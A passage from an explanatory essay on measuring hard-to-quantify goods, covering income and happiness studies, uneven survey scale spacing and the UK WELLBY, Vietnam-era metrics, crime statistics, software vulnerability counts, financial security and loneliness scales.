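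Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to explain the conflict, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three went back to the phone data and looked at less happy and happier people separately. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all beyond that. For people in the middle it rose at a steady rate, and for the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below. Killingsworth had found a straight line partly because these two bends cancelled out.

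Kahneman and Deaton had missed the rise among happier people because of a *ceiling effect*. Someone who answered yes to questions about happiness, enjoyment and frequent smiling couldn't report being any happier, and at high incomes the average score for these positive feelings was 89% of the maximum. The questions were good at measuring unhappiness but not happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues compare them to a memory test that can detect dementia but can't rank healthy elderly people, because most of them pass it easily. Kahneman and Deaton would have been right to say that unhappiness stops falling at about $75,000.

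All of these effects are small. In the phone data, the typical happiness of people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by about five points out of 100, or a little over one point for each doubling of income. If Maria's household income is now $60,000, her $15,000 raise corresponds to about 0.4 points. The study compared different people at different incomes and didn't follow anyone through a raise, so this figure isn't a forecast for Maria. Kahneman and Deaton found that a headache had more than three times the effect of a fourfold difference in income.

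The belief that money matters mainly for life evaluation may also come partly from crude yes-or-no questions about feelings. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries over time, used several graded questions instead and found that GDP was clearly linked to both feelings and life satisfaction.

### Whether people use the scale alike

Two people who are equally satisfied may give different numbers. If the differences are random, they cancel out in a large sample. But if people in one country tend to avoid the top of the scale, that country's average will be too low however many people answer.

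Plant expects people to settle on the same reading of a scale because they want others to understand them. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station at noon. Plant thinks a happiness scale has a similarly obvious reading, in which 0 and 10 are the unhappiest and happiest that anyone actually gets, with equal steps in between. A respondent who meant each step to double the amount of happiness could hardly expect others to guess that.

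As Plant acknowledges, people might instead take 0 and 10 to be the least and most happy they have ever been. Maria's scale would then stretch if the new city made her happier than she had ever been. A 7 after the move would stand for more happiness than a 7 before it, and her reports could stay level while her life improved.

The argument is stronger for the equal steps than for the shared endpoints. Most people have only a rough idea of how happy the happiest people are. Plant suggests that their errors may average out, as guesses of an animal's weight did at a country fair, but that works only if people don't tend to err in the same direction. Someone who lives among contented people may well put the top of the scale higher than someone who doesn't.

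However people use the scale, their answers help predict later events in their lives. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that had followed people in Germany, the UK and Australia for decades. They compared each person's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year with what the person did by the next. People who gave lower numbers were more likely to move house, separate, leave their job or go to hospital. In nine of twelve comparisons, the single number predicted these events better than a set of facts such as income, education, marital status and number of children. Many of the margins were small. For moving house in Germany, satisfaction explained 9.1% of the variation and the other facts explained 8.9%. The gap was wider for leaving a job in the UK, where the figures were 4.4% and 2.0%.

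These results are strong evidence that the numbers mean something, but weaker evidence that different people use the scales alike, because the main analysis compared each person with themselves in other years. Kaiser and Oswald also found that the chance of leaving fell by roughly the same amount with each extra point. That fits a scale with equal steps only if the chance of leaving is proportional to dissatisfaction, and nobody knows whether it is.

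### How recoding the answers can change the winner

Suppose now that everyone does use the scale in the same way, and that the only doubt is about the size of the steps. Two groups answer a question with three options:

| | Low | Middle | High | Average, coded 1, 2, 3 | Average, coded 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| Group B | 25% | 45% | 30% | 2.05 | 2.35 |

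Group A is happier under the first coding and group B under the second. Both codings keep the answers in order, so if the scale is only ordinal, neither is more correct.

The reversal is possible because A has fewer people at the bottom and B has more people at the top. Ninety percent of A and 75% of B get past "low", while 20% of A and 30% of B reach "high". If *d₁* is the size of the step from low to middle and *d₂* the size of the step from middle to high, A's lead is

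*0.15 d₁ − 0.10 d₂*

The groups tie when the upper step is one and a half times the lower one, and B leads when the upper step is larger than that. If A had been ahead at both boundaries, no coding could have put B ahead.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, proved that this problem is nearly universal. They treat each answer as covering a range of an underlying, continuous level of happiness. For each group, a curve can show what share of people fall below each level. With large samples, the estimated curves for two groups almost always cross. Stretching the scale on one side of the crossing, without changing anyone's place in the order, can then put the other group ahead.

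To apply their method to the example, suppose that happiness in each group follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the boundaries between the answers lie at 0 and 1. The percentages in the table then imply an average of 0.60 for A and 0.56 for B, with B much more spread out (its standard deviation is 0.83, against 0.47 for A). Now suppose instead that true happiness is the exponential of this quantity, which gives it a log-normal distribution with a long upper tail. Everyone still gives the same answer, so the survey can't be used to distinguish the two cases, but the averages become 2.04 for A and 2.49 for B because B has more people far out in the tail.

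Bond and Lang show that several well-known findings depend on the choice between these two distributions. One concerns whether Moving to Opportunity, a US programme that helped families leave poor neighbourhoods, made people happier. Another is the Easterlin paradox, the claim that average happiness does not rise in the long run as a country gets richer.

*How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) examines the second case using US survey answers from 1973 to 2006. As income per head rose, fewer people called themselves "not too happy", but fewer also called themselves "very happy". With the three answers coded 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly. It would have risen if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". But even the most extreme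 recoding didn't make the rise statistically significant. Bond and Lang did find a significant rise, but they allowed happiness to vary with income among people who gave the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik consider the assumptions this requires speculative.

Nobody in this debate disputes the mathematics, but Plant replies that Bond and Lang offer no evidence that people use scales so unevenly. That is true, although for a long time their critics also had little direct evidence that people use scales evenly. The best they had was a 2008 study by Andrew Oswald, in which people marked their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall". The marks rose almost in proportion to their measured height.

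### How uneven the steps are

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a result can be reversed with the question of how uneven the steps would have to be. They define the "cost" of a set of steps as

*C = √(Var(Δ) / max Var(Δ))*

where *Δ* is the list of steps between neighbouring answers and *Var* is their variance. The maximum is the variance that would result if the whole length of the scale fell into a single step. *C* is therefore 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single jump separates everyone below some point from everyone above it. With three possible answers, *C* is simply the difference between the two steps divided by their sum. Groups A and B tie when the steps are 1 and 1.5, which gives 0.5/2.5, or 0.20. The coding 1, 2, 4 goes further than it needs to and costs 0.33.

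To find out how large *C* is in practice, Kaiser and Lepinteur recruited 1,268 people in the UK and used four methods:

- They put the standard life-satisfaction question to half the sample, and told the other half to treat the steps on the scale as equal. If people already did so unprompted, the two sets of answers should match. The mismatch implied a *C* of 0.105.
- They asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 10 and later to give it in feet and inches, then checked whether each extra point went with the same number of centimetres. This gave 0.111.
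- They did the same with weight, which gave 0.151.
- They explained that steps can be unequal and let people show their own spacing with sliders on a screen. The average was 0.105, and 42% of people said their steps were equal.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call a *C* below 0.15 "plausible", one from 0.15 to 0.30 "conservatively-plausible", and anything higher "implausible". The tie between groups A and B falls in the middle band.

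Such different methods gave similar amounts of unevenness, which is reassuring, but they placed it on different parts of the scale, so researchers can't simply correct for it. The lower limit of 0.15 is also rather tight, since the statistical margin around the weight estimate runs from 0.115 to 0.229. If 42% of people had equal steps, the average for everyone else in the slider test must have been about 0.18.

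Kaiser and Lepinteur call the lowest band "mild", but how much unevenness that allows depends on the number of answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, *C* stays just inside the band even if half the steps are two and a half times as big as the other half. On a scale with only three answers, a ratio of one and a half is enough to push *C* to 0.20. They note that the same *C* allows more bending on very long scales. Since their bands come from questions with eleven answers, these bands probably make the tie between A and B look harder to reach than it is. This fits Kaiser and Vendrik's report that people seem to depart further from equal steps when they have as few as three options.

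Kaiser and Lepinteur applied these bands to published research. They searched the thirty leading economics journals from 2010 to May 2025 for papers that explained individual well-being scores, found 97, and reproduced 73. These contained 28,522 estimates of how some factor, such as marriage or a tax reform, relates to well-being. Of these estimates, 18% would change sign under at least one plausible spacing of the scale. If any spacing that preserves the order of the answers is allowed, the share rises to about 60%.

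Those percentages make the literature look shakier than it is. Four-fifths of the estimates concern background variables that the original papers never printed. The statistically significant estimates that the papers do discuss almost never change sign under plausible spacing. Results from natural experiments and randomised trials are also more robust than those from other designs. Economists study risk-taking and trust with similar scales and much less concern, yet more of those estimates are reversible. In the top five journals, some spacing could reverse 56% of estimates about risk-taking and 58% of those about trust, compared with 41% for well-being.

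Borderline results lose significance more easily. Of the estimates with a *p*-value between 0.01 and 0.05, 87% can lose their significance under plausible spacing, while about 95% of those with a *p*-value below 0.001 stay significant under any spacing.

### What this means for the price of a point

The results are much worse for questions of *how much*. Nine of the studies estimated the effects of both unemployment and household income. Assuming equal steps between points on the scale, unemployment went with a fall in well-being of 0.39 standard deviations on average, beyond the effect of the lost income, and a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income went with a gain of 0.16. The ratio of the two is about 2.4, but under plausible spacing the average ratio could be anything from about zero to 10.

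Because income enters as a logarithm, differences between these ratios become much larger differences in compensation. At a ratio of 2.4, a person's income would have to grow about elevenfold to make up for being unemployed. At a ratio of 10 it would have to grow 22,000-fold, and at a ratio of zero the person would need no compensation, which is too wide a range for setting a benefit level.

The direction of an effect on average happiness is more reliable than its size because it depends on fewer assumptions. If losing a job moves people down at every point of the scale, it lowers the average whatever the spacing between answers. But how much it lowers the average depends on the spacing at the points where most people move. If unemployment mostly pushes people from 4 to 3 and extra income mostly lifts them from 7 to 8, widening the gap between 3 and 4 makes unemployment look worse without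 changing the apparent effect of income.

The British government puts a price on these steps. *The Green Book* (2026), the Treasury guidance that departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, defines a *WELLBY* as a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. A background paper, *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, recommends a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY. The Treasury set the lower end of its range to be as consistent as possible with the value it already used for a year of healthy life, and based the upper end on research into what people would pay for more life satisfaction. The conversion is linear, so a point is worth £13,000 whether someone goes from 2 to 3 or from 8 to 9.

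Suppose one project raises satisfaction by 0.3 points for a year among 1,000 people near the bottom of the scale, and another raises it by 0.4 points for a year among 1,000 people near the top. At £13,000 a point, the first is worth £3.9 million and the second £5.2 million. If steps in the lower half of the scale were a third bigger than steps in the upper half, the projects would be worth the same. That would require a *C* of about 0.05, less than half the lowest estimate from the four methods. Results from one of those methods, the instruction to treat the steps as equal, suggested that steps near the bottom are slightly bigger.

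A department can therefore be fairly confident that a well-studied project raises life satisfaction. It should be much less confident that one project is a third better than another, or that the benefit in pounds exceeds a cost of similar size. The sensible response is to test the spacing of the scale's steps along with the other assumptions. Officials already have to calculate "switching values", which show how far an assumption would have to change before the preferred option was no longer the best, and they could do the same for the spacing. If a project still comes out best when the lower steps are assumed to be twice as wide, the price is good enough for that decision.

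The Green Book offers some protection against false precision by telling officials not to reject a project merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a threshold, and not to rely on any single summary figure. The guidance on well-being dates from 2021. When an MP asked on 23 June 2026 whether the Treasury planned to update it, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the new edition of the Green Book and made no commitment (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

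### Supplementing GDP in 2026

Gross domestic product, the value of what an economy produces, is the most influential proxy for national welfare, although Simon Kuznets, who helped develop it, warned against using it that way. In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to propose measures to use alongside it. The group's report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, nearly half of them taken from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

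The 31 include life satisfaction, the share of people who feel safe walking alone near home after dark, and the share who felt lonely "a lot of the day yesterday". The loneliness question has the same yes-or-no form as the ones Kahneman and Deaton used. That form does no harm here, because the aim is to count lonely people and not to find out how happy everyone else is. The group thinks that some human rights violations, such as torture and forced disappearances, "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics" and that governments should monitor them in other ways.

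The experts left open whether the dashboard should also produce a single number. They accept that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off when one indicator rises and another falls. They also see GDP's narrowness as part of its strength, since a single figure is easy to communicate and compare. But to combine life expectancy, homicides and life satisfaction, someone has to decide how much each counts, and the experts regard this as a value judgement that better statistics can't remove. They recommend further work on a few headline indicators and suggest that explicit weights would at least make the trade-offs visible.

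Governments haven't agreed on headline numbers either. In September 2026, UN member states received a paper that drew on more than 160 submissions. According to the United Nations (2026), some contributors want no headline number, some want a few and others want a single index. Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia and are meant to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

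Some countries have already gone ahead. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics. In Britain the Office for National Statistics (ONS) expanded its well-being dashboard from 44 measures to 60 in 2023, then found that it couldn't update them all every quarter. Since May 2026 it has updated the full set once a year and published a shorter list of seven, including life satisfaction, each quarter. The evidence on scales gives little reason to worry about using life satisfaction to track rises and falls over a few years, provided that people don't change how they use the numbers in that time.

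## How security is measured by counting events

The UN experts' dashboard includes both the number of homicides and the share of people who feel safe walking alone after dark. Either can improve while the other gets worse, because people use "security" to mean two different things. In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952), the international relations scholar Arnold Wolfers distinguished objective security, the absence of threats to what a nation already has, from subjective security, the absence of fear that someone will attack it.

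Each sense needs its own measure. A researcher has to ask people or watch how they behave to find out whether they are afraid. Measuring the danger they are in requires knowing how likely a loss is and how bad it would be, which the people at risk may not know. After the First World War, France asked for extra guarantees against Germany, but other members of the League of Nations suspected hysteria and wanted an objective assessment of the danger. Wolfers thought nobody could provide one in advance, because the chance of a future attack is always a matter of judgement, although hindsight sometimes shows who exaggerated.

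Wolfers thought a nation could have more or less security, so levels of security can be at least partly ranked. But two nations may want protection over different periods. At Versailles the British offered France short-term guarantees, while the French expected the German danger to become acute only after about ten years. Ranking those guarantees would have required first deciding which years mattered.

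Security is hard to count because it consists of harm that doesn't happen. Wolfers called it "a negative value so to speak". People therefore count failures, such as burglaries, attacks and accidents, and treat a low number as a sign of safety. But serious failures are rare, so a low number may be luck. Burglars and enemy armies, unlike floods, can also find out what defenders are watching and do something else.

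### Ten years without a burglary

Maria has lived in her flat for ten years and nobody has broken in. Suppose that the chance of a burglary is the same every year, *p*, and that one year has no effect on the next. The chance of ten clean years in a row is then *(1 − p)¹⁰*. The highest risk that fits her record at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26*

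So Maria's record is compatible with a yearly burglary risk of up to about 26%. Even at that very high risk, one in twenty people would go a decade without a burglary. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that her risk is below 26%. To work that out, she would also need to say how likely she thought each level of risk was before she moved in. In recent years, burglars have hit one or two in every hundred households in England and Wales annually, so if Maria lived there, she would learn far more about her risk from local burglary figures than from her own experience.

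The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell whether a precaution works. If a better lock cuts the yearly risk of a break-in from 4% to 2%, the chance of a decade without one rises from 66% to 82%. Such a decade is only about 1.2 times as likely with the better lock, so Maria would be wrong to give the lock much credit for hers.

Researchers address this by pooling many homes. When no events occur in *n* independent trials, the upper limit is roughly *3/n*, so 300 homes without a burglary for a year would put the limit at about 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in one year, they would need about 2,300 homes with the lock and as many without it. Pooling is feasible for locks, but a government that wants to know whether its army has deterred an invasion has only one country to observe.

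The assumptions that years are independent and that risk is constant can also fail. Burglars often return to a home they have already robbed, so a burglary in one year makes another more likely in the next. If every flat in the building gets the same lock, burglars may start coming through the windows, which would change the risk.

### Body counts and hamlet grades in Vietnam

The US war in Vietnam had no front line whose movement could show who was winning. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. That strategy made enemy deaths the obvious thing to count. Units reported their kills, and commanders compared units by the totals.

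Soldiers could easily inflate the body count by guessing how many people an air strike had killed, counting the same body twice, or reporting dead civilians as fighters. In Operation Speedy Express, which ran from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported almost 10,900 enemy dead in the Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons. Its commanders said that night fighting and helicopter attacks had made weapons hard to recover. An internal Army report later concluded that there may have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

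Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had served in Vietnam and published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Nearly two-thirds replied. Only 2% of them called the body count a valid way to measure progress, and 61% said that units often inflated it. One general called the counts "a fake" and "totally worthless", and another blamed the exaggeration on the interest shown by people like Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense. The generals were looking back on a lost war and had a reason to blame a civilian, but some were also admitting to false reporting in their own service.

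The Army also tried to measure security directly. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, American district advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets every month from A to E on 18 indicators, half about security and half about development. The system averaged the grades, so a new clinic could offset guerrillas who still came at night. Averaging also treated the steps between grades as equal. Many advisers spoke no Vietnamese and had dozens of hamlets to grade, some too dangerous to visit. They also complained of pressure to show progress, since a falling grade could look like their own failure.

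At the end of 1967, the system placed about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people in relatively secure areas. A few weeks later, in the Tet Offensive, communist forces attacked more than a hundred cities and towns. The grades could have been fairly accurate and still given no warning, because advisers rated who controlled each hamlet, not what the enemy was planning.

In 1970, the Army replaced the advisers' own grades with detailed questionnaires. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions into a score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to the nearest whole grade. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), compared hamlets whose scores fell just above or just below a rounding threshold. These hamlets were nearly identical, but those rounded down were bombed more, and Viet Cong activity in them then increased. The American response to low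 grades caused this damage, and more accurate grades would not have prevented it.

The pollster Daniel Yankelovich named the *McNamara fallacy* after this style of management in a 1971 speech to marketing executives. He described four steps:

1. People measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes.
2. They disregard what they can't easily measure, or give it an arbitrary number.
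3. They presume that what they can't easily measure isn't very important.
4. They say that it doesn't exist.

In 1962 General Edward Lansdale reportedly told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that his list of indicators for the Vietnam War lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara wrote it down in pencil, then erased it and told Lansdale sarcastically that he couldn't measure it. The journalist David Halberstam described McNamara's visit to Danang in 1965, where a Marine colonel noticed that McNamara wasn't following his briefing and switched to giving everything in numbers and percentages. McNamara left calling the colonel one of the finest officers he had ever met.

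Some historians doubt that the United States lost the Vietnam War because of its metrics. Gregory Daddis argues in *No Sure Victory* (2011) that the Army collected a huge range of indicators, rather than fixating on one, without agreeing on what progress meant or which indicators mattered, so it could always find some that were improving. Others point to the weakness of the South Vietnamese government and North Vietnam's willingness to accept enormous losses, which better statistics would not have changed.

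Some of the best arguments against the strategy were also quantitative. Analysts in McNamara's department, under Alain Enthoven, found that the enemy chose the time and place of most engagements, so it could keep its losses to a level it could replace and the crossover point would never come. By November 1967 McNamara was urging President Johnson to stop adding troops and halt the bombing of the North. In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995) he accepted that some things can't be quantified but defended the body count, arguing that people fighting a war of attrition ought to count losses. The count did suit the strategy, which suggests that the strategy was the bigger mistake, though the metrics made it easier to persist with.

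### Recorded crime, victims and fear

Police records have a similar weakness, because they include a crime only if someone reports it and an officer writes it down correctly. In the United States, victims report fewer than half of violent crimes to the police. A rise in recorded crime may therefore mean that more people became victims or that victims reported more of the crimes against them.

Police officers may have a reason to record crimes incorrectly. The police constable James Patrick told a UK parliamentary committee that colleagues in London had recorded serious offences as lesser ones. The committee concluded in *Caught red-handed* (2014) that numerical targets had encouraged misrecording, and the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark from the police figures. Later that year, inspectors compared calls to the police with the crimes officers had logged. They estimated that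 police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year, and about a quarter of reported sexual offences. The inspectors blamed poor supervision for much of this, so targets explain only part of it.

When police in England began recording crime more carefully, recorded violence rose sharply, but the national crime survey showed no such rise. Anyone who judged safety by the police figures would have thought the country had become more dangerous.

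Victim surveys ask a large sample of people what has happened to them, so they don't depend on the police. But they can't interview murder victims, and they usually miss people who are homeless or living in institutions. For decades the survey for England and Wales also counted at most five incidents in a series of similar crimes against the same person. Sylvia Walby and colleagues found in 2016 that removing this limit raised the estimate of violent crime by 60%, mainly because of repeated domestic violence. The statisticians had used the limit to keep a few extreme answers from making the figures jump from year to year, but it left out much of the harm to the people who were least safe.

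A fall in recorded crime can be real even if police manipulate some of the figures. In an anonymous survey of nearly 2,000 retired New York police officers, many described colleagues downgrading crimes to improve the statistics. But the criminologist Franklin Zimring had compared the city's police figures with health department records of homicides and insurers' records of stolen cars, and found that the police figures and the outside records fell together. Lowering the figures by a few percent each year can't produce a fall of three-quarters or more.

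None of these counts measures fear. In most years of the past three decades, a majority of Americans have told the polling company Gallup that crime had risen since the year before, including in years when it was falling. Older women tend to report more fear than young men, although young men are more often victims of violence. The women's fear may be reasonable, because an older person may be much more badly hurt by a fall during a robbery. People who are afraid may also stay at home, which lowers their chance of becoming a victim, so a district's crime rate can be low partly because people are afraid.

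Survey questions can also exaggerate fear. Stephen Farrall and David Gadd asked British people how often they had felt afraid of crime in the past year. Most said they never had, and few of the others had felt afraid often. Many people who say in surveys that they feel "unsafe" after dark may be giving an opinion about their neighbourhood, or may avoid going out.

The Newark Foot Patrol Experiment (1981) found that when police in Newark, New Jersey, patrolled some areas on foot, residents noticed and felt safer, but crime did not fall. A city that counted only crimes would have judged the patrols a failure. If security includes freedom from fear, the patrols at least partly succeeded, although residents who feel safer than they are may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

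### What would show that a computer is secure

The problem that Wolfers noticed is extreme in computer security. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no observation can prove a system secure, although one successful attack proves it insecure. A system that nobody has broken into may not have been attacked yet.

Nobody can therefore refute a claim that some precaution is *necessary*. Suppose an expert says that a company will be insecure unless its staff change their passwords every three months. To refute this, someone would need to find a secure company that doesn't do it, but the expert can always reply that a company without break-ins has been lucky so far. The claim that changing passwords is *sufficient* fails as soon as someone breaks into a company that does it. So evidence can add precautions to the list of recommended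 precautions but never remove one. Herley concluded that errors accumulate, and that defenders have no systematic way to decide which precautions matter most.

The argument seems correct about claims in this all-or-nothing form. It has less force against claims about *how much* a precaution helps, which people can test. In 2010, Yinqian Zhang and colleagues studied old password records from a university and found that for 17% of accounts, an attacker who knew the previous password could guess the new one in fewer than five tries, because people made small, predictable changes. US government guidance dropped routine password changes in 2017. Researchers had shown that the changes did little good, which was enough to make the case for dropping them, even though nobody had proved them unnecessary for security in Herley's sense.

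### One hundred thousand software flaws

Defenders can't count attacks that never happened, so they often count weaknesses instead. When someone finds a flaw that an attacker could use, an authorised organisation can give it a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the American security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 flaws added to the catalogue between January and mid-November 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with the help of AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites another tally, which had reached 97,664 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

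VulnCheck also lists the flaws that attackers are known to have used. Its figure for the exploited share has stayed near 1.4% in 2026, but a steady share of a growing total still means more exploited flaws. If the share had been 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited flaws would have roughly doubled, from about 670 out of 48,000 to 1,400 out of 100,000.

According to VulnCheck's own figures in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), the company added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45%, so the ratio of newly listed to newly published flaws fell to 1.4%. It had peaked at 2.7% in late 2023, and the two growth rates imply that it was still about 1.8% in the second half of 2025.

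The 1.4% also compares two different sets of flaws, because many on the exploited list date from earlier years, so it isn't quite the share of new flaws that attackers exploit. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it becomes public, so nobody yet knows how many of this year's flaws they will eventually use. A fairer comparison gives every flaw the same amount of time. Garrity found that attackers had begun using about 200 of the flaws from early 2026 within 31 days of publication, close to the comparable figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which is less comforting.

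The total can grow without software getting any worse. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, traced most of the unexpected growth up to April to two organisations that had started assigning far more numbers. GitHub, which hosts software projects, assigned 785 in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026, partly because it numbered flaws it had already published elsewhere. VulnCheck itself went from 26 to 837. Gamblin called the raw total "a poor proxy for risk" and projected about 65,600 flaws for the year. The actual total passed that long before December, so recataloguing can't explain most of the later surge. But even a real rise in discoveries may be good news. When someone finds a flaw that has sat unnoticed in a program for twenty years and the maker repairs it, the count rises by one even though the flaw has become no more dangerous.

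Counting only exploited flaws is an improvement, but the count depends heavily on who makes it. VulnCheck has published two figures for 2025. The first, reported by CyberScoop, is 422, or 1% of the flaws published that year. The second is 884 (VulnCheck, 2026), probably larger because it includes flaws from earlier years. Google's analysts counted 127 for 2025 and, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, had already counted 141 by the end of August 2026. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows published and exploited flaws as "Two counts, never one ratio", because the number of published flaws has grown partly through more organisations gaining the right to assign identifying numbers to flaws.

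These figures are all minimums, because someone has to notice an attack before it can be listed. In November 2026, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a program that doctors use for patient records, and saw attackers use eight of its flaws. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that, as of early December, none of the eight appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. VulnCheck sells this kind of information and has an interest in showing that the official catalogue is incomplete, but anyone can check whether a flaw is in the catalogue.

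Even a perfect list of exploited flaws would count each one once, whether attackers used it against a single company or much of the internet. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, recalls the flaw in Log4j, a component so common that many organisations didn't know they had it. The article, written for the network company Cisco, also reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year and known exploited flaws 37%, and that attackers had used only 3 of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release. These figures are a good reason for a hospital not to treat all 975 flaws as equally urgent. But they don't show whether the hospital is safer than last year, which depends on what software it runs, how quickly it fixes flaws and how much harm a successful attack would do.

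### Savings, income and feeling secure

Even though money has a unit, income doesn't measure a household's financial security, which depends on what would happen if the income stopped. Suppose Maria has $12,000 in savings and spends $3,000 a month, so she could last four months without pay. If she moved to a city where she earned more but higher rent raised her spending to $4,000 a month, the same savings would last three months, although the extra pay might let her build them back up to four months of spending.

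Annual income also doesn't show the bad months, when a family that earns enough over the year can still be unable to pay the rent. For *The Financial Diaries* (2017), Jonathan Morduch and Rachel Schneider recorded what 235 low- and middle-income American households earned and spent. On average, a household had five months a year in which its income was more than 25% above or below its usual level.

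Savings seem to track felt security better than income does. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau built a 0-to-100 scale from ten questions about how well people can cope with their finances and how much they worry about them. In its 2017 national survey, scores differed more by savings than by income. People with less than $250 in savings averaged 41, and people with at least $75,000 averaged 68. Part of the link between savings and scores is built into the scale, since one question is whether people could handle a major unexpected expense.

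In *How Your Bank Balance Buys Happiness* (2016), Peter Ruberton, Joe Gladstone and Sonja Lyubomirsky matched a survey of 585 British bank customers to their actual balances, so they didn't have to rely on people's memory of their savings. They reported that people with more ready cash felt better about their finances and, through that, were more satisfied with life, even after allowing for income, investments and debts. The study observed people at only one time, so the link may arise because calm people are better at saving. Still, it suggests that people with good pay and a valuable home can feel insecure because they don't have the cash for a new boiler.

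The Federal Reserve asks Americans how they are doing financially and how they would pay an unexpected $400 bill. In 2024, 73% said they were at least doing okay, and 63% said they would pay with cash or its equivalent. Most of the other 37% would have paid another way, such as by carrying a credit card balance or borrowing from a friend or relative, though journalists often assume they couldn't find $400. Maria's friends might lend her money or give her a spare room if she lost her job. If she moves, she will have a larger salary but nobody nearby to ask, and neither her income nor her savings will show the difference.

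## How companionship is measured by scales, counts and matching

Maria wants to live near her friends mainly because she enjoys their company, though they would also take her in if she lost her job. Researchers have tried to measure companionship by asking people how lonely they feel, counting their friends and contacts, and using questionnaires to predict how well two particular people will get on.

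### Asking people how lonely they feel

The psychologist Daniel Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the UCLA Loneliness Scale in 1978 and revised it in 1980. *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* (Maes, Qualter and colleagues, 2022) covers studies that used any of eight leading loneliness questionnaires, and 64% of them used this one. The revised version has 20 statements, including "I lack companionship", "No one really knows me well" and "There are people I feel close to". People rate how often they feel each way, from 1 point for never, through rarely and sometimes, to 4 for often. Ten statements are positive, so researchers reverse the points for those. Totals run from 20 to 80, with higher totals meaning more loneliness. None of the statements contains the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves.

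Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004) had three minutes at the end of a long telephone interview with older Americans, so they cut the twenty-statement scale to three questions in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*. Interviewers ask how often people feel that they lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. The answers are "hardly ever" (1 point), "some of the time" (2) and "often" (3). There are only three because people on the phone had trouble remembering four. If Maria sometimes lacks companionship but hardly ever feels left out or isolated, she scores 4 on a scale from 3 to 9. In a second sample, which filled in the full questionnaire, scores on the three items correlated at 0.82 with scores on all twenty.

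The team chose the questions partly by statistics, looking for the statements most closely tied to a common factor behind people's answers. "I am unhappy being so withdrawn" was among the top three, but they dropped it because the wording was complicated. Maes and colleagues later reviewed each statement in the long scale and decided that this one and "I am an outgoing person" don't measure loneliness. A statement can correlate strongly with loneliness and still measure something else, such as shyness, and statistics alone won't show the difference.

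The long scale also seems to mix loneliness with a lack of social support. In *Reclassifying the UCLA 'Loneliness' Scales*, Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues asked couples, friends and relatives to answer questions about themselves and about each other. A link between one person's rating of a friend's loneliness and the friend's own rating of their social support can't come from one person's habit of giving gloomy answers. After using these cross-ratings to correct for such habits and for careless answers, they estimated that the three-question scale correlated at 0.97 with the statement "I often feel lonely". A different trio of statements, chosen to reproduce totals on the long scale as closely as possible, correlated at 0.82 with that statement and at −0.84 with a measure of social support.

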